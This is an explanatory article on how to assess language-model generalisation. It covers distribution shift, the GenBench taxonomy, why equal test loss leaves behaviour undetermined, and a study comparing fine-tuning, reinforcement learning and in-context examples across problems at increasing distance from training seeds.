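# How to judge whether a language model has generalised: new problems, changed prompts, arbitrary symbols and retained abilities

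## What generalisation means for a language model

In machine learning, a model generalises when it succeeds on inputs that were not in its training data. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For language models, "generalisation" can mean several abilities, such as answering new questions from a familiar exam or handling a clumsily worded request, and a model may have one without the others. Someone who reports that "the model generalises" may mean any of these, so nobody can check the claim unless that person states what the model learned from and what it then succeeded on.

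### One adder, five tests

Suppose a trainer wants a model to add three-digit numbers. The 900 three-digit numbers form 810,000 ordered pairs. The trainer shows the model 50,000 of these pairs with their sums, about 6% of the total, and sets the rest aside.

The usual test uses some of the sums put aside, such as 412 + 365. These form a *held-out test set*, meaning questions kept out of training but drawn from the same source as the training data. A model that had only stored its 50,000 answers would fail this test, so a high score shows that the model learned something that works beyond those answers, but not how far beyond.

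If a model solves 34825 + 16071, which is longer than any addition problem in its training, it shows *out-of-distribution extension*. This means solving problems that differ in substance from those in training, such as longer problems, new combinations of familiar parts, or problems from another domain. The prompt can also change while the numbers stay short, as in "Give me the total of 412 and 365." The new wording leaves the task and the answer the same. A model has *prompt robustness* if its answers stay equally correct when the wording or layout changes but the task does not.

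A more unusual test replaces the digits with made-up words. The prompt starts with a key (foo is 4, bar is 1, and so on through the ten digits) and then gives the sum in those words. "Foo" is an *arbitrary symbol*, a label whose meaning comes only from the prompt. The model can't use what it learned about the character "4" until it has applied the key.

The last question, "In which year did the Berlin Wall fall?", is in the set because it has nothing to do with addition. If the model answered it correctly before the addition training and now replies "412", the training has made it worse at this question. *Retention* means keeping abilities unrelated to the skill in training, and *forgetting* means losing them. To tell which has happened, we need two scores on the history test, one from the trained model and one from the *base model*, which is the model before the training run under study.

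### How a model picks up a task

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each next token (a word or a piece of one) more probable. The model gains most of its abilities at this stage. This complicates the toy case, because a real model's pretraining text very likely included web pages with five-digit sums before anyone trained it on three-digit ones.

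*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. The 50,000 sums and their solutions could be used for this. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For sums, as for most of the mathematics and code in current RL training, a program checks the answer and scores it.

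Both methods change the weights. In *in-context learning*, the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, and the effect lasts only while the prompt is present. If the trainer replaces the key in the symbol test with a few solved sums in the invented words, it becomes a test of in-context learning, because the model must work out from the examples what "foo" stands for.

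### What shifts between training and test

Write x for an input and y for the right answer. A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs occur and how often. The factor p(y|x) describes which answer goes with a given input, so in effect it describes the task. A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and its test data, in either factor or both. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, use the usual names: a covariate shift changes only p(x), a label shift changes only p(y|x), and a full shift changes both.

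The held-out sums involve no shift. Five-digit sums and reworded sums are both covariate shifts, since the inputs are new but the rules of addition are unchanged. The notation shows only that the inputs changed, not how, so it doesn't distinguish lengthening a problem from rephrasing it.

Whether the symbol test involves a label shift or a covariate shift depends on what counts as the input, x. Suppose the prompt includes a key that gives old digits new meanings, so that "2" now stands for 7. The correct answer to "2 + 2" changes from 4 to 14, which looks like a pure label shift. But if x includes the key, there is no conflict, because the whole prompt has always had one right answer. Only the input is unfamiliar. Hupkes and colleagues describe adding an indicator of task or domain to the input as a standard way to turn a label shift into a covariate one. If invented words replace the digits,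 the string itself is also new.

Whether the question about the Berlin Wall counts as a shift depends on which training data it is compared with. It is a full shift from the 50,000 sums, since both the inputs and the task are new, but hardly a shift from the pretraining text.

### The GenBench taxonomy

Experimenters who use the taxonomy of Hupkes and colleagues, known as GenBench after its website, must settle that last ambiguity, among other things. The taxonomy describes any generalisation experiment along five axes.

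| Axis | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | why anyone runs the test | practical; cognitive (does the model generalise as people do?); intrinsic (did it learn the intended task?); fairness |
| Generalisation type | which ability is at issue | compositional; structural; across tasks; across languages; across domains; robustness |
| Shift type | which factor changes | covariate; label; full; assumed; multiple |
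| Shift source | where the difference comes from | naturally different collections; natural data split on purpose; generated data on one side; generated data throughout |
| Shift locus | between which stages it lies | training and test; fine-tuning and its test; pretraining and later training; pretraining and test; several at once |

When the five-digit test is run on a pretrained model after fine-tuning, all the data is generated, and the shift is a covariate shift between the fine-tuning data and the test data. The test's motivation is most naturally classed as intrinsic. The closest type of generalisation is compositional, because a long sum recombines single-digit additions and carries that the model was already trained on.

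Hupkes and colleagues then applied the scheme to 619 experiments in 449 papers from the main archive of computational linguistics, all with some form of "generalise" in the title or abstract. The journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), raised the number of experiments to over 700. In the earlier review, more than 30% of the studies concerned transfer across domains, and 3% were motivated by fairness. The vast majority looked at covariate shifts.

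The "assumed" shifts matter most for judging today's models. In these studies, the experimenters assumed without checking that the test data differed from the training data, often because nobody outside the developer could see the training data. The share of such studies grew over the five years the review tracked. People who call a problem out-of-distribution for a commercial model are usually also guessing about what the pretraining text left out.

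Researchers use "robustness", one of the terms in the table, in different ways. In GenBench, it means that a model has learned the task itself and does not rely on accidental cues in the training data, such as the word "not" happening to occur with the answer "contradiction". Prompt robustness, as defined above, is narrower. GenBench treats robustness as a kind of generalisation. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reverses this by treating out-of-distribution performance as a branch of robustness.

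### Why equal test loss settles so little

Training drives down a number called the loss, and developers usually track the same number on held-out data. For a model that assigns probability q(y|x) to the right answer, the test loss is the average penalty

L(q) = −Σ p(x, y) log q(y|x)

where the sum runs over everything the test distribution can produce. Each term carries the weight p(x, y). An input that never occurs has weight zero, so the model may do anything whatever with it and the loss stays the same.

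Suppose one adder performs column addition on numbers of any length, and another does the same but reads only the last three digits of each number. They assign identical probabilities on three-digit sums and so have identical loss, which means that no number of held-out three-digit sums can distinguish them. But given 34825 + 16071, the first produces 50896 and the second produces 896.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give a small example of this. They trained a transformer, the network design behind current language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules define these strings: the counts match, and no a follows a b. They then gave the model openings that broke the second rule, such as abaa. Such openings have probability zero in the training distribution, so training does not determine a correct continuation.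 The completed string can still satisfy the first rule if the model adds bb, which makes three of each letter. The trained model matched the counts in 43.7% of cases. They also trained two more models with an additional signal that pushed one towards the counting rule and the other away from it. Both reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they followed the rule.

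If the loss does not determine which of these models training produces, some other factor must. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the result to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and a training procedure to arrive at one solution among many that fit the data equally well. These tendencies can be helpful. Before training, the model matched the counts in none of the cases.

Real pretraining text is so vast that almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, but a model can still fail on rare prompts with almost no effect on its average loss. If one prompt in a million is a five-digit sum, an extra penalty of 10 on each one raises the average loss by 0.00001, too little to notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning in a simplified statistical setting. However small a gap in fit one allows, some model within that gap of a good in-context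 learner gives the wrong answer where the good one gives the right answer. This is possible because long prompts full of examples are individually so improbable that errors on them barely affect the fit.

The problem also arises when nobody sets out to create it. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained small transformers on sums of up to 40 digits. Ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten ended with training loss near zero and perfect accuracy on sums of the trained lengths. On longer sums their accuracy varied widely, with some nearly perfect at 100 digits and others doing badly. A developer who looked only at the held-out score for the trained lengths would have had no reason to prefer one run over another.

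### What the word should cover

Extension and rewording are the same kind of shift on paper. Researchers disagree about whether they are the same kind of achievement.

One view, which might be called the stability view, is that coping with a reworded prompt is a form of generalisation, and perhaps the central one. A model that has really learned a task should still give the right answer when the wording changes but the answer doesn't. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) take this view furthest in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*. They require some measurable property of the model's behaviour to have exactly the same value on a prompt and all its rewordings, for every prompt. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, share the intuition that a person who can solve 2 + 5 can also solve "two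 plus five". Their 13 models, none larger than 32 billion weights, had a median accuracy of 87.4% on sums in digits and 36.4% on the same sums in English words. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) write in a footnote to *AI-rithmetic* that when the intent is clear, the form of the prompt should make no meaningful difference to an intelligent system.

Stable outputs alone don't show that a model has generalised, because a model that answers "7" to every sum in every wording is perfectly stable. Omar and colleagues set accuracy aside because average accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. That is a good reason to measure stability as well as correctness, but not to treat stability alone as generalisation. The definition of prompt robustness given earlier therefore requires equally *correct* answers.

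The rival view reserves the word "generalisation" for problems that are new in substance. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses it for success on tasks that "differ qualitatively" from a system's earlier experience. Someone who holds this view will call a failure on a reworded sum a failure of elicitation, meaning that the model has the ability but the prompt did not draw it out. The argument relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its display on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that cannot reply in the form a psychological test requires, but whose probabilities may still reveal the competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points to models' failures at counting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens with no direct access to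 the letters, so its mistake is more like an error of perception than of reasoning.

Sometimes a correct answer is marked wrong because of the *answer extractor*, the program that finds the final answer in a model's text and compares it with the key. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows a model that correctly ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" but got no credit, because the extractor read only answers inside a typeset box. After RL, the model put the same answer in a box and got credit. *Format gain*, the part of a score increase that comes from writing answers where the extractor looks, is not generalisation on either view of the word.

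So the main question is whether a model has an ability that is separate from any format and that a bad format can hide. Some evidence suggests that it does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuned models seemed to have lost 3.0 points of common-sense ability. When the experimenters asked the same 300 questions again but requested a single letter as the answer, the models showed a gain of 1.7 points instead, and the experimenters withdrew the finding. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a reason to expect ability and format to be separate. The format of an answer carries little information and a model learns it within a few examples, whereas learning to answer correctly takes many more.

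Other evidence makes the split between a model's ability and its expression look less clear. *SATQuest* (2025) reports that a model trained on logic puzzles in mathematical notation barely improved on logically equivalent puzzles told as stories or written in a machine-readable file format. If training had built a general ability that only needed the right prompt, we would expect a larger improvement. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that requiring answers in JSON, a rigid data format, lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores by 8 to 26 points compared with free step-by-step reasoning. Across models, the drop was negligible on benchmarks where a model scored above 90% in free reasoning and largest where it scored below 70%. An awkward format seems to hurt mainly when a task is near the limit of what a model can do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that format only hides a fixed ability.

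The internal evidence from de Varda and colleagues falls between the two. They located the units that each model used for sums in digits and checked whether the same units were active for sums in words. When those units were barely active, the answer was almost always wrong, as expected if the elicitation story is right. But the models sometimes answered wrongly even when the units were active.

It is legitimate to reply that the prompt failed to elicit an ability the model has, but whoever says so must show some wording or format in which the ability does appear. Otherwise, the reply is compatible with every possible result. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), written for social scientists, lists a lack of capacity and poor prompting among the possible causes of a failure, and warns that a single failure is not enough to establish a lack of capacity. A person who has to rely on the model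 may not care which was the cause, since the answer to the reworded sum was wrong either way.

A third position is that generalisation is a spectrum, defined by how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. The blogger shash42 argues for this in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, and says the word keeps changing its meaning because people treat "out of distribution" as a yes-or-no matter. The spectrum view fits the toy case well, since a four-digit sum is surely nearer to the training data than a forty-digit one. It also suggests measuring how near a test problem is, for instance by *transfer distance*, which is how little the problem shares with the training example it is compared with.

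Generalisation comes in degrees, but problems can't all be placed along a single spectrum. Bie and colleagues found that models of 2025 were sometimes better at adding longer numbers than shorter ones. GPT-5 did best when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold three digits each. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) use "generalisation" only for out-of-distribution success. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on seven other test sets for the same task. It scored 86.0% on one and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After they allowed for the score on familiar data, success on one shifted set did not reliably predict success on another. The correlation was positive for some models and negative for others.

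### How the criteria come apart

The simplest example is a lookup table that stores the 50,000 training sums. A paraphrase detector in front of it recognises any wording of a stored sum and converts it to the standard form. This system answers every stored sum correctly, however it is phrased, but cannot answer any other sum. If the table held all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, the system would pass any test of three-digit addition, reworded or not, but would still fail at 1000 + 1.

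Conversely, a model may handle longer problems but not a changed prompt. After training on 40-digit sums, the best models of Zhou and colleagues solved 100-digit sums with over 98% accuracy, but the numbers were written backwards, lowest digit first, with a marker beside each digit to show its place. Models trained on the ordinary digit order did much less well on longer sums. There is no reason to expect a model trained only on the marked, reversed notation to reply sensibly to "Give me the total of 412 and 365."

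Skill with arbitrary symbols also varies separately from the other abilities. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, five sums in invented notation and the key to that notation. It got 94% right when the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, but 40% when they were words that also formed a question, such as one about the capital of France. The sums and instructions were the same in both cases.

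Retention is the easiest criterion to satisfy alone. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the weights. If the trainer sets it to zero, the model will answer the Berlin Wall question exactly as it did before, but it will not have improved at addition.

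## Measuring how far learning reaches from a training example

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measure how far learning transfers from one training example. They build a series of test problems that share less and less with the example, and measure how much the training helped at each step.

The domain is competitive programming, where a contestant writes a program that must give the right output on a set of test inputs within a time limit. A computer can run the program against the tests, so nobody has to judge the answer, and passing by a lucky guess is almost impossible.

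### One problem at five distances

One of the training problems, or seeds, is about a maze with two rows and n columns. A girl must get from the top left cell to the bottom right one, moving between cells that share a side. Cells change one at a time, from ground to lava or back, and after each change the program must print whether a route exists. Lava blocks the route exactly when a lava cell in one row is directly or diagonally opposite a lava cell in the other. The program therefore only needs to keep a count of such pairs and print "Yes" whenever the count is zero.

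Zhang and colleagues describe a seed by four attributes: the programming language of the answer, the story, the exact specification (the input and output format, the tests and the algorithm that passes them), and the broad family of algorithms. They define each level as removing one more of these.

| Level | Test problem | Shared with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| D0, exact recall | the maze, answered in Python | everything |
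| D1, implementation transfer | the maze, answered in C++ | story, specification, family |
| D2, context transfer | a trolley on two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen | specification, family |
| D3, category match | the fewest buses needed between two cities on a road network | family |
| D4, unpaired | whether a tree-shaped network with one added link has a path of exactly k steps | nothing by design |

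The railway problem is the maze problem with a different story. Segments replace cells, closures replace lava, and the input and output formats are identical, so a program that solves the maze also solves the railway. To make these variants, the experimenters had GPT-5.2 solve the seed problem and then rewrite it with a new story. Gemini-3-Pro checked whether the two problems were equivalent, then solved the new one without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original tests. About 85% of the new problems passed the equivalence check the first time, and the experimenters regenerated the rest.

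D3 problems are much less closely related to their seeds. The bus problem and the maze both concern networks of points and links, but a program for one is little help in writing the other. The experimenters matched these problems by categories as broad as "data structures" or "mathematics". The D4 example is also a network problem, and 17% of the D4 problems share a category with their seeds by chance. So the big change in similarity is between D2 and D3, where the seed's program stops working, and D3 is not far from D4.

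The first steps don't always build on each other either. By definition, D2 changes both the language and the story. But in one experiment the D2 prompt included a hint that only the description differed from the seed, so the answers there seem to be in Python again. If so, D1 changes only the language and D2 only the story, and a model need not do worse at D2.

### The set-up, and why recall is held equal

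The benchmark has 64 seeds from Codeforces, a contest site, and four variants of each, for 256 test problems in total. The base model is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model with 4 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The experimenters chose seeds on which it passed fewer than 60% of the test cases on average but produced at least one correct program in eight attempts. D3 and D4 problems had to meet the same conditions. In the evaluation, each model wrote eight programs per problem, and its score at a level is the share that passed every test.

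The model learned from the seeds by SFT, by RL or in context. For SFT, each reference solution was a piece of reasoning followed by a Python program. For RL, which used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model wrote eight programs for a seed. Each program scored 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. For in-context learning, the experimenters put one solved seed in the prompt.

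Comparing the finished models would confuse how far learning reaches with how much each model learned. If one method's final model solves 80% of the seeds and another's solves 50%, the first will probably do better on the railway problem too, perhaps only because it learned more about the maze. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved each model at intervals during training, tested every saved version on the seeds, and compared only versions with about the same D0 score, an approach they call matched memorisation.

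Matching SFT and RL on recall doesn't match them on other quantities, such as training steps. SFT needed 1,900 steps to reach a D0 score of about 0.7, and RL needed 220. Each SFT step covers 64 examples, so the model had seen the same 64 solutions about 1,900 times by then. Matching on a different quantity can give a different result. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) matched the two methods by number of question prompts and found them comparable in mathematics.

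"Memorisation" is also a poor description of what RL does here. The SFT model may be reciting a program it was trained on, but the RL model never saw a reference solution and solves the maze with programs of its own. Equal D0 scores mean that the two models do equally well on the seeds, but they may do so in different ways. That difference alone may explain some of RL's advantage at D1, since a model that works the maze out by reasoning can also do it in C++.

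### Gain, normalised gain and the near-far gap

Write r(i) for the base model's score at level i and r′(i) for the score after learning. The gain is the difference:

Gain(i) = r′(i) − r(i)

A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 closes half of the remaining distance to a perfect score, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 closes a sixteenth of it. The normalised gain takes this into account by dividing by the headroom:

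NormGain(i) = Gain(i) / (1 − r(i))

At D2, the base model scored 0.29 on the retold problems, and the RL version with a D0 score of about 0.7 scored 0.43. Training therefore gained 0.14 of the available 0.71, closing about 20% of the distance to a perfect score.

The near-far gap is the average normalised gain at D1 and D2 minus the average at D3 and D4. For this RL model, the gains from D1 to D4 are 50.5%, 19.9%, 11.1% and 15.5%. The near average is 35.2%, the far average is 13.3%, and the gap is 21.9 points. For SFT at the same recall, the gains are 26.3%, 0.0%, −7.9% and −2.6%, which gives a gap of 18.4 points.

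SFT has a smaller gap than RL but did worse at every level. The gap measures how steeply the gains fall, not how high they start, so a model that learned nothing has a gap of zero. The gap can be interpreted safely only alongside the average gain over the four levels, which was 0.18 for RL and 0.03 for SFT.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at equal recall

| | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
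|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SFT | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| RL | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Paired solved seed in the prompt | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 69% of the seed problems, but it scored only 29% on the same problems with a new story, the same as the base model.

The failed programs suggest why. GPT-5.2 sorted them by their first error. On the original seeds, the base model chose an unsuitable algorithm 116 times, the SFT model 62 times and the RL model 44 times. On the retold problems, the counts were 177, 172 and 125. The SFT model had evidently learned which algorithm went with which text, and it lost most of its advantage over the base model when the text changed. At D1, 17.6% of the SFT model's C++ programs failed to compile, averaged over training, compared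 with 5.5% of the RL model's, perhaps because imitating so much Python had damaged its C++.

The 1,900 passes over the same solutions do not seem to explain SFT's limited reach beyond the seeds, because earlier SFT checkpoints scored much the same there. At step 100 the model scored 0.42 on the seeds (D0), 0.41 at D1, 0.29 at D2 and 0.19 at both D3 and D4. Over the next 1,800 steps D0 rose by 0.27, D1 by 0.03 and D2 not at all. Under RL a similar rise in D0 took D1 from 0.34 to 0.63. Which method is ahead depends on the D0 score at which they are compared. At a D0 score of about 0.4, SFT was ahead of RL at D1.

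Zhang and colleagues stress RL's advantage near the seeds. But in their table, RL's lead over SFT is 0.19 at D1 and 0.14 at each of the other three levels, so beyond D1 it hardly depends on distance. RL also gained 0.12 on the unpaired problems at D4, which were designed to share nothing with the seeds, so that gain did not come from learning about mazes. RL probably made the model somewhat better at contest problems in general, or at finishing a program within the length limit.

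If the same general improvement also raised scores on the retold problems, it accounts for most of the 0.14 gained there and leaves about 0.02 for anything the model carried over from a particular seed. The same subtraction leaves 0.26 for the C++ versions. On this reading, RL clearly carries a solution into another programming language, but there is little evidence that it carries one into another story. That evidence is slightly stronger at a D0 score of 0.8, where the remainder for the retold problems is 0.06. D4 is both the hardest level and the control for the other three, so a test of this kind should include such a level.

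Differences this small are well within the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is a question's true pass rate and σ² the variance of a single answer to it. Miller works through a case in which pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. With 64 questions and eight answers each, the standard error comes to about 0.04. Two models that answer the same questions, with scores that correlate at 0.5, differ with a standard error of about 0.04 as well, which makes a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.08.

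RL's lead of 0.14 is outside that interval, but the leftover 0.02 at D2 is within it. The leftover's own interval is wider, roughly 0.11 either way, because D2 and D4 contain different problems. So the data do not rule out a fair amount of transfer from maze to railway. Sampling more answers would barely narrow the intervals, since four fifths of the variance comes from the choice of questions. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which was large in the addition models of Zhou, Alon and colleagues.

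### Why an example in the prompt helps up to D2 and then hurts

With the matching solved seed in the prompt, the model scored 0.63 on the retold problems, well above either trained model. The maze program in the prompt is already a correct answer to the railway problem, so the model only has to recognise that the two problems are the same. At D1 it must also translate the program into C++, which may be why it scored a little lower. Oddly, at D0 the model still failed about a third of the time, even though the prompt contained a correct answer to the same question.

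At D3 the prompt no longer contains an answer, and the score dropped to 0.17, compared with 0.24 with no example. At D4 it dropped to 0.10, compared with 0.22, so the example hurt performance at both levels. A second table of what seems to be the same condition gives 0.10 at D3. In a control, a randomly chosen solved seed also lowered the score below the no-example baseline at every level, including D0. No seed is the right partner at D4, so the "paired" example there is effectively random, and the paired and random conditions both scored 0.10.

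Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, found the same kind of damage in mathematics. They gave reasoning models good worked solutions to problems chosen for their similarity to the test question. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. They attributed this to models copying steps from similar problems without carrying over the strategy behind them. In one case, the question didn't allow three chairs in a row to be occupied. The worked example was about adjacent pairs, and the model answered as if no two adjacent chairs could both be occupied. This mistake is a risk with D3, because the example belongs to the right family but has the wrong solution.

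Wang and colleagues let a model reason with the example present, then removed the example before the final answer. Scores recovered somewhat but stayed below those without any example, so part of the harm seems to happen during the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also changed what the example contained. With only the seed's code in the prompt, the model's pass rate at D2 was 64.4%. Adding pseudocode, which sets out the algorithm in plain steps, raised this to 71.1%. Also adding a sentence saying that both problems had the same solution raised it to 80.1%. These hints made it easier for the model to recognise the match. At D3 and D4, where there was no match, the pass rate stayed between about 10% and 14% with every version of the prompt.

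Outside an experiment, someone has to find the matching example first. A language model that read all 64 seed statements in full picked the right one every time up to D2. A search by text similarity found it for only 47.5% of the retold problems, and the model's score at D2 fell from 0.63 to 0.44. Whether in-context learning "transfers to new stories" therefore depends partly on how well the search works.

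### Hints, self-distillation and rejection sampling

The next comparison, at a D0 score of about 0.6, covers changes to the two training methods.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Self-distillation | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
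| RL | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| RL with pseudocode hints | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| RL with key-idea hints | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

In rejection-sampled SFT, the base model writes many solutions, a program discards those that fail any test, and the model then trains on the rest. This method did no better than ordinary SFT at D1 but came close to RL at D3 and D4. SFT's poor scores far from the training example therefore depend more on which solutions the model imitates than on imitation itself. SFT on solutions by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored lowest, with 0.17 at D3 and 0.14 at D4. Those solutions were the least predictable to the base model, its own were the most predictable, and the reference solutions were in between.

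The gains from rejection sampling on problems far from the seeds also came early. At step 100, the model scored only 0.38 on the seeds but already scored 0.35 at D4, and further training on the seeds did not raise the D4 score. This fits better with a general improvement that depends little on the choice of seeds, and is hard to explain as knowledge spreading outwards from them.

Self-distillation uses one model in two roles. The teacher sees a problem x together with a worked solution c, and the student sees only x. The student writes an answer, and training reduces

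D_KL( π_student(· | x) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, c) )

a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, which is zero when they agree. In effect, the student learns to behave as if the example were in its prompt. It did well at D1 and D2 and fell below the base model at D3 and D4, which is also what an example in the prompt does.

This seems to contradict *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which introduced this version of the method and reported better out-of-distribution results than SFT, but the two studies agree on tasks close to the training data. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model facts about natural disasters in 2025, then asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year. Self-distillation got 98% right and SFT 80%. These questions still depend on facts in the training set,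 so they are close to it, as the railway is to the maze. Model size may also matter. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, self-distillation trailed SFT at 3 billion weights and led it by four points at 7 billion. The Spectrum's model has 4 billion.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the far loss. A model expresses less doubt when it is given the solution. On a set of 100 problems, its answers then contained about 9 words such as "wait" or "maybe" on average, compared with about 183 when it worked unaided. When they trained a model on 800 of these confident answers, all correct, its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct answers written without help reduced the score to 51.0%.

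Kim and colleagues then ran a related form of self-distillation on between 1 and 512 training questions. With up to 128 questions, the model quickly scored well on those it trained on, but its scores on other tests fell further the fewer questions it had. The Spectrum uses 64 seeds, so its result is what one would expect from this account. But The Spectrum does not report how often its self-distilled model expressed doubt on the far problems, so the explanation is still a guess.

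Hints during RL address a different difficulty. GRPO learns from differences within a group of attempts, so if all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. A hint in the training prompt makes some successes likely. With hints, the model reached a D0 score of 0.6 after 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. It matched plain RL at D1 and D2 but scored about 0.10 lower at D3 and somewhat less than that below it at D4. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a related result, that success with a hint carries over better to solving the same problem without one when the model relies on the hint less. This result does not cover transfer to other problems, where the Spectrum's hinted models fell behind plain RL despite solving the seeds equally well.

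A developer who tracked only the seeds and their near variants would have preferred the hinted runs, because they reached the same result in less than half the steps.

### How far the results extend

These results come from one domain and mainly one small model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison of SFT and RL on a Llama-based model with 8 billion weights. At a D0 score of about 0.5, RL scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher than SFT at all four levels. They also ran the original model with 256 seeds. RL kept its lead at D1 and had a smaller lead at D2, but the two methods scored about the same at D3 and D4. RL's advantage on distant problems is therefore the least secure of the main findings.

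Difficulty also rises with distance. The seeds have an average Codeforces rating of 1,706, the D3 problems 1,905 and the D4 problems 2,076. The base model does about equally well on every set because the experimenters filtered the problems by the model's success rate. Even so, a gain of 0.10 may not be equally easy to make on each set, so some of the decline from D1 to D4 may be due to harder problems.

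The distances are also measured from the seeds, not from the pretraining text. The seeds are public problems, and the base model may have seen some of them, or some of the D4 problems, in pretraining, which has to be checked separately. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) show how much pretraining exposure can matter. They pretrained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Most of the problems were set in one context, and a varying share, all very simple, were set in a second. The RL problems were split equally between the two contexts. RL taught the models to solve even long problems in the second context when it made up 1% of pretraining, but failed there when its share was 0.1% or zero.

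## Testing new combinations, greater lengths and rare languages

Whether a problem is new in substance depends on what the model has already seen, which outsiders rarely know. An experimenter who trains a small model from scratch knows every string in its training data, but people don't rely on such models in practice. Testing a commercial model in an obscure domain provides more evidence about the models people use, but the experimenter can only estimate how new the problems are.

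Either kind of test needs a control question as well as a hard one. If a model gets 34825 + 16071 wrong, it has failed to extend to longer sums only if it can add single digits and carry. It also matters whether the training data determined the rule being tested. Three-digit sums did not do so for the two adders with identical loss.

### Letter strings with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained transformers from scratch on short strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Most problems consist of a string and two operations. The model writes the result of the first operation, then the final answer. The intermediate result is its chain of thought,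 the working a model writes before it answers.

| Condition | Training | Test | Correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | APPL with F1 F2 | APPL with F1 F2 | NCCY, then CCYN |
| Recombined operations | APPL with F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2 | APPL with F1 F1 | NCCY, then APPL |
| Recombined letters | APPL with F1 F2 | PALP with F1 F2 | CNYC, then NYCC |
| New letter | APPL with F1 F2 | APPY with F1 F2 | NCCL, then CCLN |

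The model got every chain exactly right on familiar operations but only 0.01% right on recombined ones, and none when training had covered only one pair of operations. The score fell from 100% to zero when the letters were either recombined or new.

One model had trained only on applying F1, which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, followed by F2, which moves the first letter to the end. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because two shifts of 13 cancel out. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models replay patterns from training and that their apparent reasoning is a mirage.

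The training data allow a milder interpretation of these results. In the recombined condition, every training example that began with F1 continued with F2, so "after F1, do F2" fitted the data as well as "do the operation named by the second label". Two operations make only four pairs, which gives a model little evidence that operations can be combined freely. The new-letter test similarly lacks information about where Y comes in the alphabet, so the model has to guess what F1 does to it.

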